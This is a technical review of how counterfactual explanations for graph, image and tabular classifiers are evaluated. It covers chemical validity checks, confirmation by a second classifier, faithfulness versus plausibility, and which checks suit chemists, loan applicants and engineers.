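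The check detects atoms with too many bonds but not atoms with too few, because RDKit fills the missing bonds with hydrogen. If acetone is stored without its hydrogens and an explainer deletes every bond, RDKit reads the remaining atoms as three molecules of methane and one of water, and all four pass. RDKit also doesn't test whether a molecule is stable or has a plausible shape. For example, the blog Blopig describes a flat, eight-membered carbon ring written as aromatic, which passes although the real compound is buckled and not aromatic.

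### Testing the flip on another classifier

The second check is for adversarial edits, which often depend on the exact weights of one model. If a flip reflects something the model learned from the data, a similar model with different weights should usually change its prediction too.

Researchers first used this test on images. In 2021, Hvilshøj and colleagues proposed an "oracle score", the share of counterfactuals that both the classifier being explained and a second classifier assign to the target class. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) used a committee of alternative classifiers but counted every case in which the classifiers agreed. An explainer that returned its inputs unchanged would score well on that version, since classifiers trained on the same images mostly agree about them.

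Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, counted only successful flips. They also distilled the second classifier from the first, meaning that they trained it to reproduce the first one's predictions, starting from different random weights. Their non-adversarial rate is

$$\mathrm{NA} = \frac{\text{flips that also hold for the second classifier}}{\text{all flips}}.$$

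Distillation matters when a model relies on a shortcut. In one experiment, Bender and colleagues added a copyright tag to photographs of faces so that it correlated with smiling. If a model relies on the tag, a counterfactual that removes it is a correct explanation. A distilled classifier has probably learned the same shortcut, so its prediction will also change, whereas the prediction of a classifier trained on photographs without tags would not.

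All four explainers in the comparison use a diffusion model to keep the images realistic. On the photographs with tags, DiME changed 88.5% of the predictions, but only 12.4% of those flips held for the second classifier. On the photographs without tags, it changed all the predictions, and 91% of the flips held. Realistic generation helped but did not prevent all adversarial flips. SCE, the paper's own explainer, had a non-adversarial rate of 96% on a dataset of synthetic squares, which fell to 41% without the diffusion model.

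SCE has an advantage in this test because it searches on a smoothed model distilled from the classifier, so its counterfactuals are likely to also work on another distilled model. A similar concern arises in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026), where one method had extra training that rewarded it for getting the intended prediction from a classifier, and did much worse without that training.

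The choice of second classifier may matter less for ranking explainers. The chest X-ray study rescored every counterfactual with six public classifiers of varying quality, and the rankings of the methods were nearly the same, with an average rank correlation of 0.95. The study set a separate decision threshold for each classifier, using real images, so that differences in calibration would not distort the flip rates.

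### How GDCE-I reuses recorded noise

Bechtoldt and Bender applied both checks to graphs in a benchmark published in August 2026, where they also introduced their explainer GDCE-I. Like the explainer in their 2025 noise-level experiments, GDCE-I uses a diffusion model, but it also records the randomness needed to reproduce the input.

A diffusion model chooses each atom and bond type at random from its predicted probabilities $p_k$. GDCE-I makes the choice as

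$$\text{type} = \arg\max_k\,(\log p_k + g_k),$$

where the $g_k$ are random numbers from a Gumbel distribution. This selects each type with exactly the probability $p_k$, but separates the model's prediction from the noise.

GDCE-I adds noise to the input step by step and stores each intermediate graph. It then works backwards with the input's original class as the label. For every atom and pair of atoms, it draws values of $g_k$ that make the model choose the type in the stored graph. Reusing these values with the original label reproduces the input exactly, while reusing them with the target class changes a type only where the new probabilities differ enough to change the model's choice.

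Suppose an atom has recorded noise of 0.5 for carbon and 0.2 for nitrogen, and the model gives carbon a probability of 0.7 and nitrogen 0.3. Adding the noise to the log probabilities gives carbon 0.14 and nitrogen −1.00, so the atom is carbon. If the target class shifts the probabilities to 0.5 each, the atom stays carbon. If it shifts them to 0.4 for carbon and 0.6 for nitrogen, the atom becomes nitrogen.

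To keep edits small, GDCE-I starts from a lightly noised version of the input and moves to noisier ones until the prediction changes.

Replacing GDCE-I's recorded noise with fresh noise made little difference on Mutagenicity, even though the recorded noise is central to the method. The fresh-noise version changed every prediction, compared with 97.0% for GDCE-I. In 87.6% of its attempts, the flip also held for the second classifier, compared with 88.6% for GDCE-I. The fresh-noise version also preserved slightly more edges and atom types. Most of GDCE-I's success therefore seems to come from the diffusion model and the search over noise levels.

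### Results with one shared classifier

Bechtoldt and Bender tested six explainers on Mutagenicity, Benzene, PROTEINS and TWITTER. A PROTEINS graph represents a protein's helices, sheets and turns, and its label is whether the protein is an enzyme. A TWITTER graph links words that occur together in a tweet, and its label is the sentiment. Within each dataset, they used the same classifier for every explainer. They averaged the results over five runs of 100 test graphs, except on PROTEINS, where they did a single run on all 174 test graphs.

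The tables show the share of all attempts that produced a confirmed flip, meaning one that also holds for the second classifier. The molecule score is explained below. The first table covers Mutagenicity.

| Explainer | Flip rate | Confirmed flips | Modification ratio | Molecule score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CF² | 0.622 | 0.510 | 0.604 | 0.508 |
| C2Explainer | 0.688 | 0.558 | 1.390 | 0.002 |
| XPlore | 0.922 | 0.586 | 0.387 | 0.050 |
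| UCExplainer | 0.158 | 0.148 | 0 | 0.088 |
| D4Explainer | 0.138 | 0.132 | 0.403 | 0.120 |
| GDCE-I | 0.970 | 0.886 | 0.343 | 0.744 |

For the other datasets, each pair of numbers gives the flip rate and the confirmed flips.

| Explainer | Benzene | Benzene, molecule score | PROTEINS | TWITTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CF² | 0.566 / 0.550 | 0.000 | 0.759 / 0.730 | 0.194 / 0.130 |
| C2Explainer | 0.666 / 0.610 | 0.092 | 0.431 / 0.374 | 0.054 / 0.036 |
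| XPlore | 0.670 / 0.598 | 0.206 | 0.805 / 0.649 | 0.142 / 0.082 |
| UCExplainer | 0.202 / 0.184 | 0.092 | 0.241 / 0.224 | 0.532 / 0.474 |
| D4Explainer | 0.290 / 0.290 | 0.290 | 0.132 / 0.121 | 0.000 / 0.000 |
| GDCE-I | 0.888 / 0.858 | 0.360 | 0.851 / 0.747 | 0.996 / 0.954 |

GDCE-I had the most confirmed flips on all four datasets. The second classifier made the largest difference to XPlore on Mutagenicity, where it rejected more than a third of XPlore's flips. D4Explainer produced few flips and nearly all were confirmed, but an explainer that succeeds only on easy inputs can be expected to have a high non-adversarial rate. Comparing explainers by confirmed flips as a share of all attempts is therefore fairer.

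### What the molecule score measures

The paper gives two molecule scores for GDCE-I on Mutagenicity, 0.744 in the main comparison and 0.816 in two follow-up experiments, although both carry the same column heading and describe the same 500 attempts. They measure different things:

- **0.841** is the share of flips that RDKit accepts, which is closest to the paper's written definition.
- **0.816** is the share of all attempts that changed the prediction and passed RDKit (0.970 × 0.841).
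- **0.744** is the share of all attempts that did both and also held for the second classifier.

The paper's conclusion describes 0.744 in this last sense, and the other results are consistent with that reading because no explainer's molecule score exceeds its share of confirmed flips. The difference between 0.816 and 0.744 shows why the second classifier is needed. For about 7% of inputs, GDCE-I produced a rule-valid molecule whose new prediction the second classifier did not confirm.

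Because the score combines three conditions, it may not show which one an explainer failed. RDKit accepted only one of C2Explainer's 279 confirmed flips on Mutagenicity. It accepted 254 of CF²'s 255, a higher pass rate than for real molecules. But CF² only deletes bonds, and it deleted 60% of them on average. In the GNNX-BENCH experiments, CF² left no connected molecule on this dataset, so most of the 254 accepted results are probably fragments with added hydrogen.

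On Benzene, RDKit accepted none of CF²'s confirmed flips, probably because the dataset marks ring bonds as aromatic. Deleting one leaves the others still marked aromatic but no longer in a ring. The high pass rate on Mutagenicity suggests that its rings are mostly stored as alternating single and double bonds, so breaking one would leave an ordinary chain. The same kind of edit can therefore pass or fail depending on how the file stores ring bonds.

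### What else affects the comparison

Some explainers return continuous values. Bechtoldt and Bender converted these to definite atoms, bonds and edges, then checked whether the prediction still flipped. D4Explainer normally counts a flip while edges still have fractional weights, so the flip can disappear when only edges with weights above 0.5 are kept. UCExplainer's mixed atom types had to be converted to single types. The conversion seems right because a molecule can't contain part of a bond, but it makes these flip rates lower than the original methods would give.

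C2Explainer, XPlore and D4Explainer do not predict bond types, so each added edge counted as a single bond, the most lenient choice because a single bond uses the least valence. This could rarely help on Mutagenicity, because the dataset includes hydrogen atoms as nodes and most atoms already have all their bonds, as in acetone. De Sanctis and colleagues had warned that XPlore might violate valence, so its score of 0.050 reflects a known limitation.

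When Bechtoldt and Bender gave each method the classifier from its own paper instead of the shared one, C2Explainer's flip rate on Mutagenicity rose from 0.688 to 0.984, and its modification ratio fell from 1.390 to 0.084. Its score of 0.002 may therefore reflect the pairing of method and classifier more than the method in general. CF²'s flip rate was also higher with its own classifier, at 0.820, while GDCE-I's was slightly lower, at 0.908.

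With a classifier that distinguishes bond types, GDCE-I's share of confirmed flips on Mutagenicity fell from 0.886 to 0.628, and its molecule score fell from 0.744 to 0.534. UCExplainer, the only other method that could be tested this way, scored 0.068.

Bechtoldt and Bender designed both the benchmark and the winning method. GDCE-I can learn from the classifier's predictions on the training graphs, much as the second classifier does, which could make the second classifier more likely to agree with its flips. The shared protocol makes the comparison more informative than one assembled from separate papers, but no independent group has repeated it yet.

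### When both classifiers make the same mistake

Benzene offers a rare chance to check the second classifier itself, because it is easy to see whether a molecule contains a benzene ring. Bechtoldt and Bender did this for GDCE-I with the classifier that distinguishes bond types, which labelled every real test molecule correctly. Among the counterfactuals that RDKit accepted, 86.4% had gained or lost a benzene ring as the new prediction required. The rest should have gained a ring but did not.

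The second classifier detected few of these errors. In 500 attempts, about 20 accepted counterfactuals had the wrong label, but the second classifier disagreed with only about five flips of any kind. So at least 14 or so counterfactuals had the wrong label even though they satisfied the domain rules and the second classifier confirmed them. Two networks trained on the same graphs can make the same mistake on unfamiliar ones, so their agreement is weaker evidence than checking the motif directly.

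Such a check is less conclusive for mutagenicity, but chemists know some of the chemical groups that cause it. Bechtoldt and Bender selected 116 test molecules that had a nitro group on a benzene ring and that the classifier predicted to be mutagenic. GDCE-I changed the prediction for 115 of them, and 93.0% of the counterfactuals altered the nitro group or its attachment to the ring. RDKit accepted 72.2% of the counterfactuals.

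### Stronger guidance gives more flips and fewer molecules

GDCE-I's guidance strength sets how much the target class steers generation. Bechtoldt and Bender compared strengths of 1, 3 and 5 on Mutagenicity.

| Guidance strength | Flip rate | Flips that held | Flips RDKit accepted | Flipped and accepted, of all attempts | Modification ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.740 | 0.944 | 0.852 | 0.630 | 0.394 |
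| 3 | 0.970 | 0.913 | 0.841 | 0.816 | 0.343 |
| 5 | 0.998 | 0.896 | 0.776 | 0.774 | 0.274 |

Raising the guidance strength from 3 to 5 produced 14 more flips in 500 attempts but about 21 fewer usable molecules. The edits also became smaller while the share of valid molecules fell, so the setting with the worst validity would have ranked best on flip rate and edit size. Bechtoldt and Bender conclude that strong guidance pushes graphs away from the data. The lower pass rate supports this, although they did not measure a distribution distance. The decline in the number of flips that held is less certain because it is about as large as the variation between runs.

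They chose a strength of 3, partly because, according to their text, it also gave the most confirmed flips. The text gives 0.879 for a strength of 5, but their table gives 0.894, which is consistent with the table's other columns and slightly above the 0.886 for a strength of 3. A strength of 3 still makes sense because of the molecules, but choosing it on the same test attempts that supply the main results may favour GDCE-I slightly.

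### Are the edits necessary and in the right place?

In a comparative study from September 2026, Villia and colleagues checked whether individual edits made sense, without using RDKit or a second classifier. They tested six published explainers, most of which can add as well as delete edges, on seven graph-classification and four node-classification datasets. For graph classification, they compared the explainers with a baseline that searched through small combinations of edits.

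Its measures include motif proximity, the share of edits that touch the motif, and minimality, the share of smaller combinations of the edits that leave the prediction unchanged. Suppose a counterfactual has three edits, and only one of them affects the prediction. Of the six ways to apply one or two edits, three omit that edit and leave the prediction unchanged, so minimality is 0.5.

The table shows a synthetic dataset with four motifs and the BBBP molecules. Edits are the average number per counterfactual.

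| Explainer | Four motifs: flip rate | Edits | Motif proximity | Minimality | BBBP: flip rate | Edits | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search baseline | 1.00 | 1.2 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 1.6 | 1.00 |
| GCFExplainer | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 16.8 | 0.67 |
| CF² | 0.61 | 6.8 | 0.97 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 2.1 | 0.89 |
| D4Explainer | 1.00 | 5.8 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.90 | 10.5 | 0.73 |
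| RSGG-CE | 1.00 | 4.3 | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.34 | 4.7 | 0.99 |
| GIST | 0.79 | 31.1 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 28.0 | 0.70 |

No explainer did best on every measure. On the four-motif data, CF² nearly always edited the right place but deleted more than necessary, while RSGG-CE made fewer unnecessary edits but mostly edited the wrong place. GCFExplainer has an edit count of one but a minimality of 0.50 because the edit count covers only its best counterfactual for each graph, while minimality is averaged over all of them.

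On Graph-SST5, a dataset of sentences, D4Explainer needed about 31 hours of training, while RSGG-CE needed 14 seconds. In node classification, CF-GNNExplainer changed every prediction on three of the four datasets with one to three deletions on average, but only 39% of predictions on the fourth, Tree-Cycle.

Flip rates also differ widely between papers. D4Explainer changed 90% of the predictions on BBBP in this study, but only 21% in the experiments of De Sanctis and colleagues. Each group trained its own classifiers and explainers, and they may have converted D4Explainer's fractional edges differently.

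### Replacing valence rules in other graphs

Bechtoldt and Bender focused on molecules because valence makes unrealistic edits observable, and they reported no rule check for PROTEINS or TWITTER. Some rules still follow from what the nodes and edges represent. Each node should have exactly one type, which excludes UCExplainer's mixed atoms. In a citation network, a paper cannot cite one that appeared much later. In a protein graph, an edge between neighbouring parts of the chain cannot disappear while both parts remain in place, and changing an edge between distant parts would require the protein to fold differently.

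Sentence graphs may have a stricter rule, that each graph must be a tree. Those in Villia and colleagues' study average about one fewer edge than nodes, as a tree does. If a dataset contains only trees, deleting an edge always splits the graph and adding one always creates a cycle, so every permissible change must combine a deletion with an addition.

Social networks have few domain rules. Friendships may have to be mutual, and a platform may limit their number, but almost any two people could be friends. An analyst can instead specify which edges are plausible. C2Explainer accepts a larger graph containing the permitted additions, and can add nothing outside it. XPlore's settings for individual edges are weaker because they only change starting values, which the search can override, so the result still needs checking.

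An analyst can also derive rules from the data by looking for properties that every training graph shares, such as being connected or having at most a certain number of edges per node type. Held-out graphs then show how often real examples break a rule, as the 97.6% pass rate does for Mutagenicity. If many break it, the property is only a tendency and belongs in the distribution distance.

Even a graph that obeys all such rules may be meaningless. On TWITTER, GDCE-I preserved 96% of the edges but replaced about half of the words in each tweet, and nearly all its flips held for the second classifier. Neither check tests whether the new words could form a tweet, so a person would have to read them.

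## Deciding how much realism the explanation needs

The reason someone wants an explanation determines which of the checks described so far are worth applying. *CountARFactuals* (2024) gives the usual argument for realism, that people can act on a counterfactual or use it to contest a decision only if it is plausible. But requiring strict realism can hide how the classifier works, and some people need to see the unrealistic cases.

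### How a realistic explanation can mislead

Suppose a bank's model approves anyone who earns at least £45,000 and ignores savings. An applicant earns £30,000 and has saved £1,000. The closest counterfactual raises only the income. An explainer that uses a generative model has learned that people who earn £45,000 usually have about £8,000 saved, so it may raise both. The result is realistic and changes the prediction, but the applicant would wrongly conclude that the bank requires more savings.

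Undoing each change separately can reveal this. The model still approves with savings back at £1,000, so the change to savings came from the generative model, not the classifier. Villia and colleagues' minimality score uses the same idea.

Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, object in general that if a separate model supplies knowledge of what real inputs look like, the explanation no longer depends only on the classifier. Explanations from CounterFlow, the image explainer by Sevellec and colleagues, depend quite loosely on the classifier. They train a network to turn each image into a similar real image from the target class. The classifier sorts the training images into classes, and an extra loss term rewards changes that produce the target prediction. If two classifiers sort the images identically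 but rely on different features, only that extra term can make their explanations differ.

Altmeyer and colleagues illustrate the problem by using three explainers to turn a handwritten 9 into a 7 for a simple network that recognises over 90% of digits correctly. The method of Wachter and colleagues produced an image almost indistinguishable from the original 9. The method of Schut and colleagues, which searches for inputs the network classifies with high confidence, produced something like an adversarial example. REVISE, which searches the latent space of a variational autoencoder, produced a much more plausible 7. The network assigned all three images a very high probability of being a 7.

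An auditor who saw only the REVISE image might think the network had correctly learned what a 7 looks like. The other two images show that it also classifies images as 7s when no person would read them that way.

### What a strange flip does and does not explain

The reply is that a flip on an unfamiliar input says little about decisions on familiar ones. In an example by Freiesleben, a bank's application form asks for the number of pets. Suppose that changing this from one to three turns a refusal into an approval. Many real applicants have three pets, so the model is using an irrelevant feature on ordinary applications. Now suppose that the flip requires 400 pets. The model has no training examples there, and the number of pets may have no effect at all between zero and five. The bank should fix the fault if anyone can type 400 into the form, but it doesn't explain an ordinary refusal.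 (In a linear model it would tell us something, because each extra pet then has the same effect everywhere.)

An auditor can test whether a strange flip matters more widely by varying the changed feature within its normal range on real inputs and counting how many predictions change. If hardly any do, the feature does not drive decisions.

A strange flip is not necessarily an error. On Freiesleben's account, an adversarial example must be misclassified, so it must have a correct label. A molecule whose carbon has five bonds cannot exist, so it is neither mutagenic nor non-mutagenic, and the classifier's answer for it is not wrong in this sense. Freiesleben thinks the dangerous adversarial examples are realistic inputs that the model has not seen. If so, a realism filter would not remove them.

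Browne and Swift (2020) argue in *Semantics and explanation* that counterfactuals and adversarial examples are the same mathematical object and differ only in the meaning of their features. People understand "£15,000 more income" but not a slight change to hundreds of pixels. Freiesleben answers that researchers also construct adversarial examples for tabular data, where every feature has a meaning. An example would be a loan application that lists two invented pets to get approval. Freiesleben's criterion seems more useful for an auditor, since an easily understood change can still lead to a wrong prediction.

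### Plausible versus faithful

Altmeyer and colleagues separate two properties that the word "realistic" tends to blur. For a target class $y'$ and a classifier with parameters $\theta$,

$$\text{plausible: } x' \sim p(x \mid y'), \qquad \text{faithful: } x' \sim p_\theta(x \mid y').$$

A counterfactual is plausible if it could have come from the real distribution of the class, and faithful if it could have come from the distribution the classifier has learned for that class. If the classifier has learned the class well, the two distributions are close and one counterfactual can be both.

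The distribution $p_\theta$ comes from the scores the classifier gives each class before converting them to probabilities. The energy $\mathcal{E}_\theta(x \mid y')$ is the negative of the score for $y'$, so inputs with low energy count as typical of that class. Altmeyer and colleagues sample such inputs by starting from a random input and repeatedly moving it towards lower energy, with a little random noise at each step. *Unfaithfulness* is the average distance from a counterfactual to these samples, and *implausibility* is its average distance to real members of the target class.

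Their explainer, ECCCo, needs no generative model. It minimises

$$L_{\text{clf}}(x', y') + \lambda_1\, d(x, x') + \lambda_2\, \mathcal{E}_\theta(x' \mid y') + \lambda_3\, \Omega(x').$$

The first two terms are the usual ones for changing the prediction and staying near the input. The third favours inputs that are typical of the target class according to the classifier. The last penalises uncertainty using conformal prediction, which calibrates the classifier on held-out data and then lists every plausible class for an input. Unfamiliar inputs tend to get longer lists and so a larger penalty.

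The table compares two groups of networks on California Housing, a dataset of house prices. The second group also learned to generate realistic inputs during training. Lower values are better.

| Explainer | Ordinary networks: unfaithfulness | Ordinary networks: implausibility | Networks that also generate: unfaithfulness | Networks that also generate: implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
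| REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| Wachter and colleagues' search | 4.04 | 1.13 | 1.71 | 0.99 |

REVISE's realistic counterfactuals have almost the same implausibility in both cases, so you can't tell from them that one group of networks learned the data much better than the other. With ECCCo the difference is obvious. This is good evidence that realistic counterfactuals can hide how poor a model is.

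The evidence that ECCCo is *faithful* is weaker. ECCCo minimises energy, and the samples that define faithfulness also have low energy, so the measure favours it by design. Even so, its unfaithfulness on the ordinary networks is only 9% below that of the plain search. The meaning of $p_\theta$ is also debatable for a network that learned only to classify. A linear classifier's score, for instance, keeps rising as an input moves further in the right direction, so its "most typical" inputs lie infinitely far from the data. Altmeyer and colleagues noticed that ECCCo sometimes overshoots when it minimises energy without enough regularisation.

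The faithfulness measure also needs gradients, so it can't be used with decision trees. Using it on graphs would mean replacing the sampler's small continuous steps with steps that add or remove whole edges.

### Changing the model instead of the explainer

If faithful counterfactuals look implausible, one can blame the classifier and retrain it. *Counterfactual Training*, by some of the same researchers, does this. During training, an explainer (ECCCo in the main experiments) generates counterfactuals for the current classifier, and the loss includes the term

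$$\mathcal{E}_\theta(x^+ \mid y') - \mathcal{E}_\theta(x' \mid y'),$$

where $x^+$ is a real input from the target class. Minimising it makes real inputs more typical in the classifier's eyes and the counterfactuals less so. As the counterfactuals come to resemble real inputs, the two effects cancel out.

Another term reuses unfinished counterfactuals, in which no feature has yet changed by more than a small limit, to train the classifier to keep the original label for them. The paper treats them as adversarial examples because the change is small, whereas Freiesleben's criterion is misclassification.

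The experiments used four synthetic datasets, four real tables and MNIST, and compared each new classifier with an ordinarily trained network. They measured implausibility with IP, the average distance from the counterfactuals to real members of the target class, and IP*, the unbiased squared MMD with a Gaussian kernel of fixed width 0.5. The table shows the percentage reduction in each, so a negative number means the counterfactuals became less plausible. Results marked "n.s." were not significant at the 1% level.

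| Dataset | Reduction in IP | Reduction in IP* | Flip rate, ordinary → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate clusters | 26% | 51% | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Concentric circles | 59% | 94% | 0.51 → 1.00 |
| Interlocking moons | 20% | 8% (n.s.) | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Overlapping clusters | −2% (n.s.) | −28% (n.s.) | 0.98 → 0.86 |
| Adult | 0% (n.s.) | 34% | 0.99 → 0.68 |
| California Housing | 11% | 63% | 1.00 → 1.00 |
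| Credit card default | 10% | 50% | 1.00 → 0.72 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 11% | 25% | 1.00 → 0.94 |
| MNIST | 6% | −70% (n.s.) | 1.00 → 1.00 |

The largest improvement was on the concentric circles. It would be doubtful if IP were the only evidence, because IP, like the Mahalanobis distance, can give the empty centre of a ring a better score than points on the ring. The centre is nearer to the ring's points on average than any point on the ring is. The MMD does not have this flaw, and it fell even more than IP did.

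The MMD fails on MNIST. Its standard error is 218 percentage points, probably because a kernel width of 0.5 is far too narrow for images with 784 pixels. The sample images from the new classifier look like digits, unlike those from the ordinary one.

On Adult, IP did not change but IP* clearly fell. The paper attributes the unchanged IP to the dataset's many categorical features, which make it hard to generate counterfactuals during training. The fall in IP* also needs some caution, because both measures cover only successful flips and the flip rate on Adult dropped by almost a third.

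The new classifiers also resisted adversarial attacks better. Accuracy on normal data stayed about the same, except on Give Me Some Credit, where it fell substantially. When the researchers barred changes to age, counterfactuals needed 66% less change on Give Me Some Credit but 18% more on the credit card data.

Retraining a model doesn't help explain decisions made with the earlier version. A bank that refused an applicant last month has to explain the model it used then, however implausible that model's counterfactuals are.

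### What people do with realistic counterfactuals

In *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) found that less realistic counterfactuals helped people more, contrary to what developers usually assume. Participants in an online game tried to make a pack of aliens grow by feeding it leaves from five kinds of plant. They were not told that the pack grew with the amount of plant 2, provided they also fed it one or two leaves of plant 4 or at least four of plant 5.

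After every second round, participants saw a choice that would have worked better. One group saw the closest such choice, while the other saw "plausible" ones, which Kuhl and colleagues took only from the model's training data. They recruited 100 people and analysed data from 74 after removing careless players.

The group shown the closest counterfactuals had significantly larger packs in the last two of the twelve rounds, although the difference over the whole game was not significant. Both groups found the explanations equally useful. When asked which of the five plants mattered, the group shown the closest counterfactuals classified 2.85 correctly on average, and the group shown plausible ones classified 3.21. That difference could easily be chance, but only the group shown plausible counterfactuals did better than guessing. Close counterfactuals may have helped people choose the next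 meal without helping them understand the rule.

The study is weak evidence against realism because no meal in the game was impossible. The full dataset contained every combination of plants, and Kuhl and colleagues trained the model on a small sample so that the two kinds of counterfactual would differ. A "closest" meal could therefore be missing from the sample and still be ordinary. The experiment shows that larger changes are harder to learn from, but it didn't test whether people benefit from impossible ones.

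Other studies that asked people for their opinions gave more support to realism. In *Evaluating the Practicality of Counterfactual Explanation*, participants found counterfactuals from CARE, a method with several objectives, more practical than those from Wachter and colleagues' search. Förster, Hühn and colleagues say in *User-centric explainable AI* that people find a counterfactual coherent if it shows a realistic or typical situation. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025) analysed 206 people's ratings of 30 counterfactuals. The best predictors of satisfaction were whether the changes seemed feasible and whether people trusted them to work. But a person who likes an explanation may rate it highly on everything, so these correlations don't show that feasibility causes satisfaction.

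Even among realistic options, people want different things. Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, showed 20 people pairs of ways to reverse a loan refusal, after removing odd suggestions such as a lower income. Participants chose the option closer to the original application in only 64% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Some would rather change jobs than borrow less. Many rejected an option because one of its changes was too big for them.

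Röber, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, still describe experiments comparing subtypes of explanation as largely nonexistent. There is little basis yet for a general rule about how much realism people need, so it makes more sense to start from what a particular user wants to do.

### A chemist, a loan applicant and an engineer

| Check | Chemist who wants a molecule to make | Applicant who wants advice | Engineer looking for faults |
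|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction changes | required | required, on the bank's current model | required |
| Hard rules | required | required, including features the applicant can't change | record, don't filter |
| Distance to real members of the target class | required | required | record, and use it to set priorities |
| Second classifier | required | useful if the bank may retrain | record disagreements, don't discard them |
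| Undoing each change | optional | required | required |
| Final check | laboratory test | the applicant's own limits | the correct label |

Suppose a chemist has 100 mutagenic molecules and wants a non-mutagenic variant of each. At the rates Bechtoldt and Bender reported for GDCE-I, about 74 attempts would give a molecule that RDKit accepts and both classifiers label non-mutagenic. The chemist should then discard any that have broken into fragments and compare each remaining molecule with its nearest real non-mutagenic neighbours. The MMD is useful only for choosing the explainer.

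Faithfulness matters less here, because a new molecule that the laboratory finds harmless is useful even if the classifier was right for the wrong reason. None of these checks shows that anyone can synthesise the molecule, so the chemist also needs a plausible way to make it before ordering a test.

**The applicant** needs to know which changes the bank's model requires. Undoing each change in turn to check whether it is required removes those that only tend to accompany the required ones, like the extra savings in the first example. Some features also depend on each other, and the explainer in Bobek, Bałec and Nalepa (2026), *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints*, uses dependencies specified by experts or learned from data. It penalises violations but doesn't forbid them, so the result still needs to be checked for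 them.

The next step is to ask which changes the applicant finds difficult. Choudhury and colleagues divide each change by the range of its feature, multiply it by a personal weight and add the results. Suppose incomes span £100,000 and loans span £50,000. Earning £10,000 more then counts as 0.1 and borrowing £10,000 less counts as 0.2, so the usual distance favours the higher income. If the applicant finds a change in income three times as hard, the scores become 0.3 and 0.2, which favours the smaller loan. If a raise of more than £5,000 is impossible, the higher income is ruled out whatever its score. This effort seems worthwhile, since *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) cites evidence that a counterfactual that doesn't fit the person's needs may be worse than a plain list of important features.

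Freiesleben points out that an applicant who spends five years reaching the required salary is also five years older, and the model may reject the new application because of age. The bank can check this by adding five years to the applicant's age before it runs the model.

A counterfactual that alters only race or gender is useless as advice, but it may be the best evidence of discrimination if the applicant wants to contest the refusal. The bank should therefore keep it, even though the applicant can't change those attributes.

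**The engineer** should search without a realism constraint and sort the results afterwards. Freiesleben imagines a postal service that pays €5 for every item it sends to the wrong address, and whose classifier reads a 0 surrounded by random dots as a 5. A realism filter might well discard that image, even though anyone could draw the dots on an envelope. The engineer would still have to print and photograph the image, because an attack on the pixels may not still work afterwards.

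If an edit flips one classifier's prediction but not a second's, the flip is still a fault in the first classifier. If both make the same mistake, the cause may be the training data. Either way, someone has to supply the correct label by looking at the digit or counting the cycles in the graph.

How urgently a fault needs fixing depends on whether the inputs that trigger it can reach the model. If RDKit screens every molecule before it reaches the classifier, errors on molecules with five-bonded carbon can be fixed later. Wrong predictions on realistic inputs should be fixed first, because they will occur even if nobody attacks the model.
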